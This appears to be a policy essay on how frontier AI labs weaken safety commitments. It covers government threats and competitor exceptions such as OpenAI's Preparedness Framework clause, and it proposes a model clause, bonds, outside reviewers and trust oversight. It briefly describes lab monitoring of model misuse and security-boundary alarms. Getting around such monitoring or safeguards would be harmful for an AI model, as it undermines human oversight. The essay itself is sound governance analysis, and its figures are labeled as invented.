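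A better test would compare each lab's legal document with its voluntary one to see whether firm promises moved between them or disappeared. Legislators could also reduce labs' incentive to promise less by setting minimum standards for frameworks. A bill introduced in May 2026 would have New York's new office do this, but the New York State Senate (2026) lists it as still in committee. Minimum standards would stop labs from escaping liability by promising almost nothing, though labs could still weaken any promise that went beyond them.

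### When a government compels the change

The law distinguishes between orders, contracts and threats. If the government had used the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions, the company would have had a strong legal defense. The act protects companies from damages and penalties for conduct that results from obeying orders issued under it. In *Hercules v. United States* (1996), which concerned makers of the herbicide Agent Orange, the Supreme Court described this protection as immunity. The protection did not entitle the companies to government reimbursement for what they had paid to settle claims.

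SB 53 does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with the terms of a contract between a developer and a federal body. It also excludes risks from lawful federal activity, so a framework need not address what the military lawfully does with a model. New York's act also excludes these risks but has no matching clause on contracts. Federal law could also override both states' laws, and Davis Polk notes that President Trump's December 2025 executive order raised the possibility of suing states over their AI rules.

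The contract exception is narrow in that a contract requiring a lab to remove a safeguard for one agency would not normally stop the lab from publishing its revised framework and a justification. If the details were secret, SB 53 would let the lab redact them for national security reasons, provided it described the redaction as fully as secrecy allowed.

A lab that gives in to a threat gets no such exception. Hegseth's ultimatum to Anthropic was neither an order under the Defense Production Act nor a signed contract. If a threat like that led a lab to weaken its framework, SB 53 would require the lab to publish and justify the change, just as it would for a change the lab had wanted for years. The lab could cite the threat as its justification, and SB 53 would not require it to produce evidence.

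The contract exception also applies regardless of who wanted the contract. A lab that invited the obligation, as Uruguay's president did with the IMF, would be as exempt as one that resisted it for months. Neither state's law requires a lab to publish the drafts and correspondence that would show whether it invited or resisted the obligation.

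## How can a commitment excuse real compulsion but not pretext?

A lab that breaks a promise because of a serious threat deserves some leniency. But if people forgive every lab that blames outside pressure, they give labs a reason to use it as a pretext. A lab can reduce this problem by stating, when it makes the promise, which events would excuse relaxing it, who decides whether one has happened, and how far the lab may then relax it.

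### Why excuses pay

In 1994 the political scientist James Fearon explained why opponents sometimes believe a government's public threats. In his model of an international crisis, each leader can attack, back down or let the dispute escalate. A leader who backs down suffers an audience cost, the penalty that voters and others impose for retreating from a public stand, and this penalty grows as the crisis goes on. Leaders who would face a heavy penalty for retreating are less likely to bluff, so opponents have more reason to take them seriously.

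Michael Tomz tested in 2007 whether people impose such a penalty. More than a thousand American adults read about a country that had sent its army to take over a neighbor. In one version, the US president stayed out of the conflict from the start. In another, the president threatened to push the invaders out and then did nothing. Disapproval was 16 percentage points higher for the president who had made the threat. The penalty grew when the president had escalated further before backing down.

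An explanation can reduce the penalty for going back on a commitment. In a survey experiment published in 2012, Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz found that people punished a president much less for backing down if the president cited new information. The president's party made little difference. People answering a survey cannot check whether the new information exists, so a false excuse might work as well as a true one.

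Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lab would gain 30 units by dropping a promise but lose 50 by angering staff, customers and investors, so it keeps the promise. If a good excuse cuts the loss by 60%, to 20 units, the lab gains more than it loses by dropping the promise, so it drops it.

These experiments concerned war, and a lab's audiences may react differently because many of them benefit when the lab loosens its rules. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, doubt that American voters would punish leaders for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary if the United States seemed to gain. Likewise, customers who wanted a more permissive model may not punish the lab that gives them one.

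The kind of excuse also seems to matter. In the Kenyan and Pakistani experiments, leaders gained little or nothing by blaming the IMF, whereas the American president gained a good deal by claiming to have learned something new. The studies differ too much for a firm comparison. But if the pattern holds, a lab does better to say that circumstances have changed than to say that it was forced, and a claim about changed circumstances is also harder to check.

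### Which costs depend on the reason?

CSET describes four kinds of costly signal, and a lab could use all of them:

- Tying hands means making a public commitment that will be expensive to break, such as a promise to test every model.
- Sunk costs come at the start, such as the price of building a testing facility.
- Installment costs continue into the future, such as paying for regular outside verification.
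- Reducible costs also come at the start, but the sender can recover them later. Research that makes models easier to interpret is an example, because it may eventually produce better products.

The extra computing power that OpenAI uses for monitoring is an installment cost, because the company keeps paying for it as long as the monitoring stays on. This spending is good evidence that OpenAI currently takes the danger seriously. But the cost is the same whether OpenAI later keeps its other promises, breaks them under threat or breaks them for profit.

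Tying hands is the only one of the four that penalizes a lab for breaking its word, so it is the natural place to make the penalty depend on why the lab did so. An exception written into the promise can reduce the penalty for a lab that proves it was forced, while keeping the full penalty for one that cannot.

Patell and Guest describe two problems for governments that also affect labs. First, breaking a commitment may become far more valuable as AI becomes more powerful, so a penalty that deters a lab today may look trivial in three years. Second, the people in charge, or their aims, may change. A sincere chief executive can make a promise that a less sincere successor has to keep. A commitment that depends on the current managers' good faith fails in both cases, which is a reason to let someone else judge the excuse.

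### What METR proposed in 2023

The idea of an exception for careless rivals dates back to the first safety frameworks. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) raised the concern that cautious developers would slow down while incautious ones rushed ahead. It suggested letting a lab continue past its own limits if the lab believed the risk from other developers was unacceptably high and had exhausted other ways of preventing it, including intensive lobbying for regulation. The lab would also have to keep working with governments on limits that would bind everyone, itself included.

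The lab then had to admit to its staff, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe, and that its own models posed an immediate risk of catastrophe. Requiring this admission would have been a good way to tell real compulsion from pretext. A company that merely wanted to sell a model sooner would be unlikely to tell a regulator that the model might cause a catastrophe, since the regulator might stop it. A lab that sincerely feared a reckless rival would have less to lose, because it would already want the government to step in.

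However, the clause had a practical flaw because it assumed that a lab would know when the danger had become unacceptable. Karnofsky now thinks he overestimated how much tests would reveal, and would tone down the language about immediate risk. An honest lab with ambiguous results could not make the confession, so it could not use the exception even if its rivals were careless.

### OpenAI's competitor exception

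OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, by contrast, has an exception for when another developer builds or releases a system with High or Critical capability without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. Under this exception, added in April 2025, OpenAI may adjust the safeguards it requires for that type of capability, subject to four conditions.

| Condition | What an outsider can check | What OpenAI decides |
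|---|---|---|
| "Rigorously confirm" what the rival did | The rival's safeguards, if the model is on sale | What counts as confirmation, and whether the safeguards are comparable |
| Find that the change does not "meaningfully increase" the overall risk | Very little | The estimate, and what counts as meaningful |
| Publicly acknowledge the adjustment | Whether it did so | When to do it and how much to explain |
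| Stay more protective than the rival, and share information to validate this | Some of it, depending on what OpenAI shares | Who receives the information, and how to compare different safeguards |

Public acknowledgment is the only condition that outsiders can check without help from OpenAI or the rival. It is valuable because it rules out a silent revision, but OpenAI could satisfy it with a sentence published on the day of the release.

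OpenAI's requirement to stay more protective than the rival is weaker than it sounds. If the rival has no filter against questions about biological weapons, OpenAI could meet the requirement with a poor one. The rule stops OpenAI from matching the least careful developer, but OpenAI could be only slightly more careful, and so could every other lab with the same clause.

The condition about overall risk depends on what OpenAI compares the new risk with. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* lists several possible baselines, including what people can do without AI, the state of the world at an earlier date, the company's own previous model, and a competitor's model. Labs have a reason to use comparisons, because catastrophes are rare and their absolute probability is hard to estimate. But a baseline set by a competitor's model changes as competitors release new models.

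Suppose, with invented figures, that the yearly risk of a catastrophe is 1% and one lab's careless release raises it to 2%. Five other labs then relax their safeguards one after another. Each adds 0.2 percentage points, which it considers too small to matter because that is at most a tenth of the existing risk. Together they raise the risk to 3%, adding as much danger as the careless release did. A better clause would fix the baseline at a date before the first release and count all the labs' relaxations together.

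OpenAI's exception also leaves out parts of METR's proposal. It does not require the company to lobby for regulation first, notify the authorities or admit that anything is unsafe. OpenAI instead has to conclude nearly the opposite, that the change adds little risk. The exception has no end date, so it does not oblige the company to restore the old safeguards when the rival improves its own.

Critics attacked the clause as soon as it appeared. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, quote Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the company, who said OpenAI was signaling that none of its safety statements were "carved in stone". That is partly unfair, because a company that publishes its conditions for backing down tells people more than one that keeps them secret, and critics can hold it to them. But Marcus was right that the wording leaves the decision with OpenAI.

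### Has OpenAI ever used it?

OpenAI has probably not formally invoked the exception, since doing so requires a public acknowledgment and there is no public record of one. When the company found in August 2026 that Astra might have Critical hacking abilities, it tightened its safeguards and did not argue that a rival's conduct entitled it to do less.

But rivals can affect OpenAI's decisions without the exception. When its Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are good enough, it considers, among other things, the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds. Because this is part of the ordinary review, none of the exception's four conditions applies, including the duty to tell the public. So a careless rival could lead OpenAI to accept weaker safeguards on a new model, and outsiders would learn of it only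 if OpenAI chose to mention it in its published reasoning. OpenAI's leadership also makes the final decision, whatever the group recommends.

Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) go further in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, arguing that the framework as a whole guarantees no particular safety practice. If they are right, the exception matters less than its critics feared, because OpenAI could already relax its safety practices without it.

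OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its legal compliance document, could limit its room to lower safeguards because of a rival. The framework contains no competitor exception, prohibits releasing a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, and requires material changes to go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. OpenAI still decides what is acceptable, but if it lowered its safeguards in response to a rival, it would still have to show that they met the framework's requirements.

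OpenAI now has a chance to improve the clause. In 2025 it wrote that it expected to update the Preparedness Framework before any model reached the Critical level, but it set no date, which made the target easy to miss. When it gave Astra that rating on 1 September 2026, it still linked to the 2025 version, although it had announced a rewrite two weeks earlier.

### A stronger clause

Business contracts have long dealt with a similar problem. A force majeure clause excuses a company from its contractual duties when an event outside its control, such as a war or a flood, prevents it from performing them. These clauses typically list the events that count, require prompt notice, and suspend only the affected duties, and only while the event lasts. They usually exclude events that the company caused or could reasonably have avoided.

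A lab could write its exceptions in the same way. Here is an example for a lab that has promised to monitor every customer's use of its models for signs of weapons development:

1. We may relax this commitment only if (a) a legal order requires it, (b) a public authority threatens us with a penalty it has no right to impose, and we have no reasonable alternative, or (c) one of the five rivals named in the annex releases a model past the same danger threshold without comparable monitoring.
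2. An outside reviewer, whom we cannot dismiss during a review, must first confirm from original documents or tests that the event happened and that we did not invite it. The reviewer has 14 days. If there is no decision by then, the commitment stands. We may obey a binding legal order at once, but the reviewer must then confirm it within 14 days.
3. We may relax the commitment only for the customers and models that the event concerns, and only as far as the event requires.
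4. On the day of the change we will publish the reviewer's finding and a redline. If the law forbids this, we will publish whatever it permits and give the reviewer the rest.
5. The exception ends after 90 days, or when the event ends if that is sooner. The original commitment then returns without any decision by us. Each renewal needs a new review.
6. We will give 180 days' notice before weakening any part of this clause.

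Without the last item, a lab could delete the clause instead of meeting its conditions. Under item 2, the commitment stands if the reviewer has not decided. OpenAI already does something similar on a much shorter timescale. If its monitoring system reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they cannot, they are expected to pause the activity.

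Competition is not coercion, so trigger (c) differs from the other two, and a lab might leave it out. If the lab includes it, the named rivals and the 90-day limit at least stop the lab from citing "the competitive landscape" indefinitely.

Suppose a ministry threatens on 1 March to bar its contractors from doing business with the lab unless the lab stops monitoring the ministry's own use. The lab gives the reviewer the ministry's letter, its correspondence from the previous six months, and a list of the alternatives it offered. On 12 March the reviewer confirms the threat, and the lab stops monitoring that ministry. If a court blocks the threat on 20 April, monitoring resumes that day. If nothing changes, it resumes on 10 June unless the reviewer approves a renewal.

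Suppose a second lab receives the same threat but had already planned to end monitoring for every customer, which would save it $300 million a year. It might hide its plans and persuade the reviewer to grant an exception, but the exception would cover only the ministry. If the ministry accounts for a tenth of the savings, 90 days without monitoring it would save about $7.4 million. To get the rest, the lab would have to give 180 days' notice and admit that the threat did not require the broader change.

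The main advantage of a narrow exception that expires is that it gives a coerced lab the relief it needs but gives a lab with a pretext little of what it wanted, even if the reviewer mistakenly accepts the pretext.

### Would the clause invite threats?

If a lab's promise includes an exception for threats, governments learn that threats work. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out in 1960 that a negotiator can gain strength by giving up the ability to concede. If a lab could not stop monitoring, a ministry would gain nothing by demanding that it stop. A lab loses that protection when it publishes the conditions under which it would give in.

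The clause weakens this incentive without removing it. If a ministry used it, an outsider would confirm the ministry's threat, which would be published unless secrecy laws applied. The ministry would also have to renew the threat every 90 days. An official who expected a court to examine the record might make a request instead of a threat. For the most dangerous actions, a lab could allow an exception only for a binding legal order. The lab would then accept that it might suffer serious harm for keeping its word, as Anthropic did in February 2026.

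Finding a reviewer is also difficult. Model Republic notes that no independent body could settle the dispute over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex before the model's release. Karnofsky has explained that Anthropic struggles to find reviewers without conflicts of interest, partly because many of its employees have friends in AI safety organizations and could become major donors to them. But he was discussing reviewers who judge whether a model might cause a catastrophe. Checking who sent a letter, when, and whether the recipient asked for it takes much less specialized knowledge, so a retired judge could do it.

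### What other devices cost

A good device is much more burdensome for a lab using a pretext than for one under real compulsion. The table applies this test to eight devices.

| Device | Cost to a lab with a pretext | Cost to a coerced lab | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advance notice | Critics and staff can object before the change | High if the deadline is days away | Needs an emergency exception, which a lab can abuse |
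| Redline | It cannot hide extra changes | Almost none | Shows what changed but not why |
| Board or trust approval | It must persuade people who may refuse | A short delay | They may see only what managers show them |
| Protected dissent | Staff can reveal earlier plans | Little, since staff can confirm the threat | Staff may own shares or fear for their careers |
| Outside audit | It must hand over drafts and correspondence | Some loss of confidentiality | Useless if the promise itself is empty |
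| Money held in bond | It may forfeit the money | It may forfeit the money by mistake | Depends on the reviewer's accuracy |
| Contract with a third party | The other party can sue | Low if the contract excuses coercion | The two parties can agree to drop the term |
| Promise that binds only when rivals join | It loses competition as an excuse | None until the rivals join | One refusal may release everyone |

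Redlines are the easiest to recommend because they burden an honest lab so little. Advance notice is harder to judge. Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept his terms, and a lab bound to give 30 days' notice could not have done so without breaking its own rule. The notice rule might have strengthened the lab's position, as Schelling's argument implies, or only ensured that it was punished. A sensible compromise is to require long notice for ordinary changes and a quick outside review for emergencies, as the model clause does.

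Protected dissent works best if employees can do more than complain. A lab could let anyone on staff who worked on a commitment attach a statement, signed or anonymous, to the announcement weakening it. An employee who had seen the plan to weaken it a year before the threat could then say so. The lab would also need to promise not to cut that person's pay or shares, because an employee with valuable stock has a strong reason to stay quiet.

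An audit can only check whether a lab kept its own promise. Model Republic argues that Anthropic would probably pass an audit of its legal compliance document because the document is easy to satisfy. The article's preferred comparison is with accounting, where a separate board writes the standards that auditors apply to companies. AI has no equivalent yet. Model Republic's connection to The Midas Project, a critic of the labs, may influence its view of Anthropic. But any company that writes the rules it will be audited against can make them easy to satisfy.

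A contract gives someone outside the lab a right to enforce the promise. For example, a lab could promise a university access to each new model for the university's researchers, and agree to pay damages if it stops providing access. The university would notice a breach and have a reason to sue. A promise to protect the general public has no such obvious partner, so the lab would have to choose a partner that benefits from enforcing the promise and does not depend on the lab for money.

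### How large should a bond be?

A lab could place money with an independent body and forfeit it if a reviewer finds that its excuse was a pretext. The right amount depends on how often the reviewer is wrong.

Suppose the lab that hopes to save $300 million by ending all monitoring must first get the reviewer's approval. A careful reviewer would reject a pretext 60% of the time, so the lab would have a 40% chance of saving $300 million, worth $120 million on average. To deter the lab, its average loss from the bond must be at least $120 million. With a 60% chance of losing the bond, that requires a bond of at least $200 million. A coerced lab that posted the same bond would lose it only if the reviewer wrongly rejected its excuse.

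| | Careful reviewer | Weak reviewer | Careful reviewer, narrow exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of rejecting a pretext | 60% | 30% | 60% |
| Chance of wrongly rejecting a real threat | 10% | 20% | 10% |
| What the pretext would gain | $300 million | $300 million | $7.4 million |
| Bond needed to deter it | $200 million | $700 million | About $5 million |
| Average loss of bond for a coerced lab | $20 million | $140 million | About $0.5 million |

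These figures are invented, but the pattern does not depend on them. If the reviewer is bad at telling coercion from pretext, the bond needed to deter pretext is so large that coerced labs lose large sums when the reviewer wrongly rules against them. A narrow exception works far better than a larger bond because it leaves a lab little to gain from falsely claiming coercion.

The calculation also shows that a fixed bond will not stay large enough. If the value of ending monitoring grew tenfold, so would the bond needed to deter it. A lab could set the bond as a share of its revenue, but even that might be too small if ending monitoring could give it the lead in a technology that transforms the economy.

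### Promises that depend on rivals

A lab that fears falling behind can promise to hold back if its rivals do. The promise barely restricts the lab until its rivals agree, and once they have, the lab can no longer use competition as an excuse. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* supports slowing development through collective action among the leading labs, along with government measures to change incentives and help with monitoring.

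If a promise to slow down takes effect only when every rival signs, a lab that does not want to slow down can safely make it, knowing that at least one company will refuse. The lab would get credit for the promise without ever having to slow down. A better commitment would require only as many signatories as the lab could realistically expect, such as three of its four closest competitors, and would set a date by which the lab will report what it did to persuade them.

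The promise must also include a way to verify whether the other labs are complying. Anthropic's remaining promises to delay depend on evidence about its rivals that it expects it often won't have. Labs would avoid some of this difficulty if they agreed to admit the same outside evaluators, because they wouldn't have to rely on each other's word.

### Testing the Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, set up in 2023, could act as a check on pretexts. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose a majority of its directors. An outsider might expect the trust to be able to veto changes that weaken the company's safety promises.

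The trustees have only a right to be consulted, as they did in 2024, according to *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*. If they thought a stated reason was false, the board could hear their advice and adopt the change anyway. The policy does not require Anthropic to publish the advice, so the public might never know they had objected.

A lab with a pretext therefore loses very little by consulting the trustees. The trustees have indirect power, since they might replace directors who ignored them. But replacing directors is slow and drastic, and the trustees may hesitate to do it over one clause in a long document. They also depend on the company for most of their information.

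The trust already has a real vote on Risk Reports that rely heavily on the danger from rivals' models. Anthropic could extend that vote to any change that weakens the RSP and require the trustees to publish their reasons. This would delay a coerced lab by a few days, or not at all if the trustees could meet in an emergency.

A veto would not have blocked every relaxation, nor should it have. The trustees might well have agreed with Karnofsky that the old pause commitment was doing harm. Their approval would still have been useful evidence, especially if they had seen the early drafts and could confirm that the public reasons matched the private ones.

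### Do rigid rules backfire?

Karnofsky would be wary of much of this. He argues that any firm commitment can do harm as well as good, because nobody can predict what AI development will look like in two years. A commitment meant to stop a lab from doing the wrong thing can stop it from doing the right thing if the lab guessed wrongly about the future.

He describes several ways this can happen. Safety staff may spend their time complying with an outdated rule instead of working on a more urgent danger. People who think a rule is unreasonable may satisfy its wording and ignore its purpose. And if a rule puts a large burden on the business for a small gain in safety, colleagues may come to resent safety work in general. He would rather get the most risk reduction for a given burden on the business, and he compares a good target to a runner's personal best, because someone trying to beat their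 own best will probably run faster than someone aiming for a world record.

This is a serious argument against fixing the details of a safeguard years in advance, but a much weaker one against fixing the procedure for changing it, because a lab can commit to a procedure without predicting how AI will develop. It can leave itself free to replace its filters, thresholds or tests while promising to give notice, publish a redline, show its evidence to a reviewer and let staff record their dissent.

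Karnofsky's experience supports the distinction. In 2025 Anthropic published a report explaining why its ASL-3 safeguards were adequate. After that, when staff proposed changing the safeguards, someone would often point out that they would have to explain the change in the next update. Karnofsky liked that this discouraged risky changes without making any particular one impossible. He also wants revising the RSP to be somewhat difficult, though less difficult than he found it with version 3.0, and thinks it should be hard "to change good policies for bad reasons". A procedure that examines reasons is one way to achieve that.

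Like legal duties, procedures may lead a lab to promise less, especially if it can strengthen a promise in a day but needs six months to weaken it. A lab could avoid this by labeling new commitments as trials that expire on a stated date unless it renews them. It could then experiment freely, because the slower procedure would apply only to commitments it had presented as lasting.

Procedural rules are also not enough on their own, because a lab could follow every step and still remove all its safeguards. It therefore needs a few fixed minimums for actions that nobody could undo, such as releasing the weights of a model that can help people make biological weapons. An automatic restoration clause cannot recover the weights once others have copied them.

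Such a procedure would probably not have been too rigid for version 3.0 of the RSP. Anthropic spent about a year preparing the change, so it could have given 180 days' notice in August 2025 and still released the policy on the same date. That would have given critics six months to examine the draft and people who had relied on the old promise time to respond. Anthropic would probably have faced more opposition, but it would still have been free to decide.
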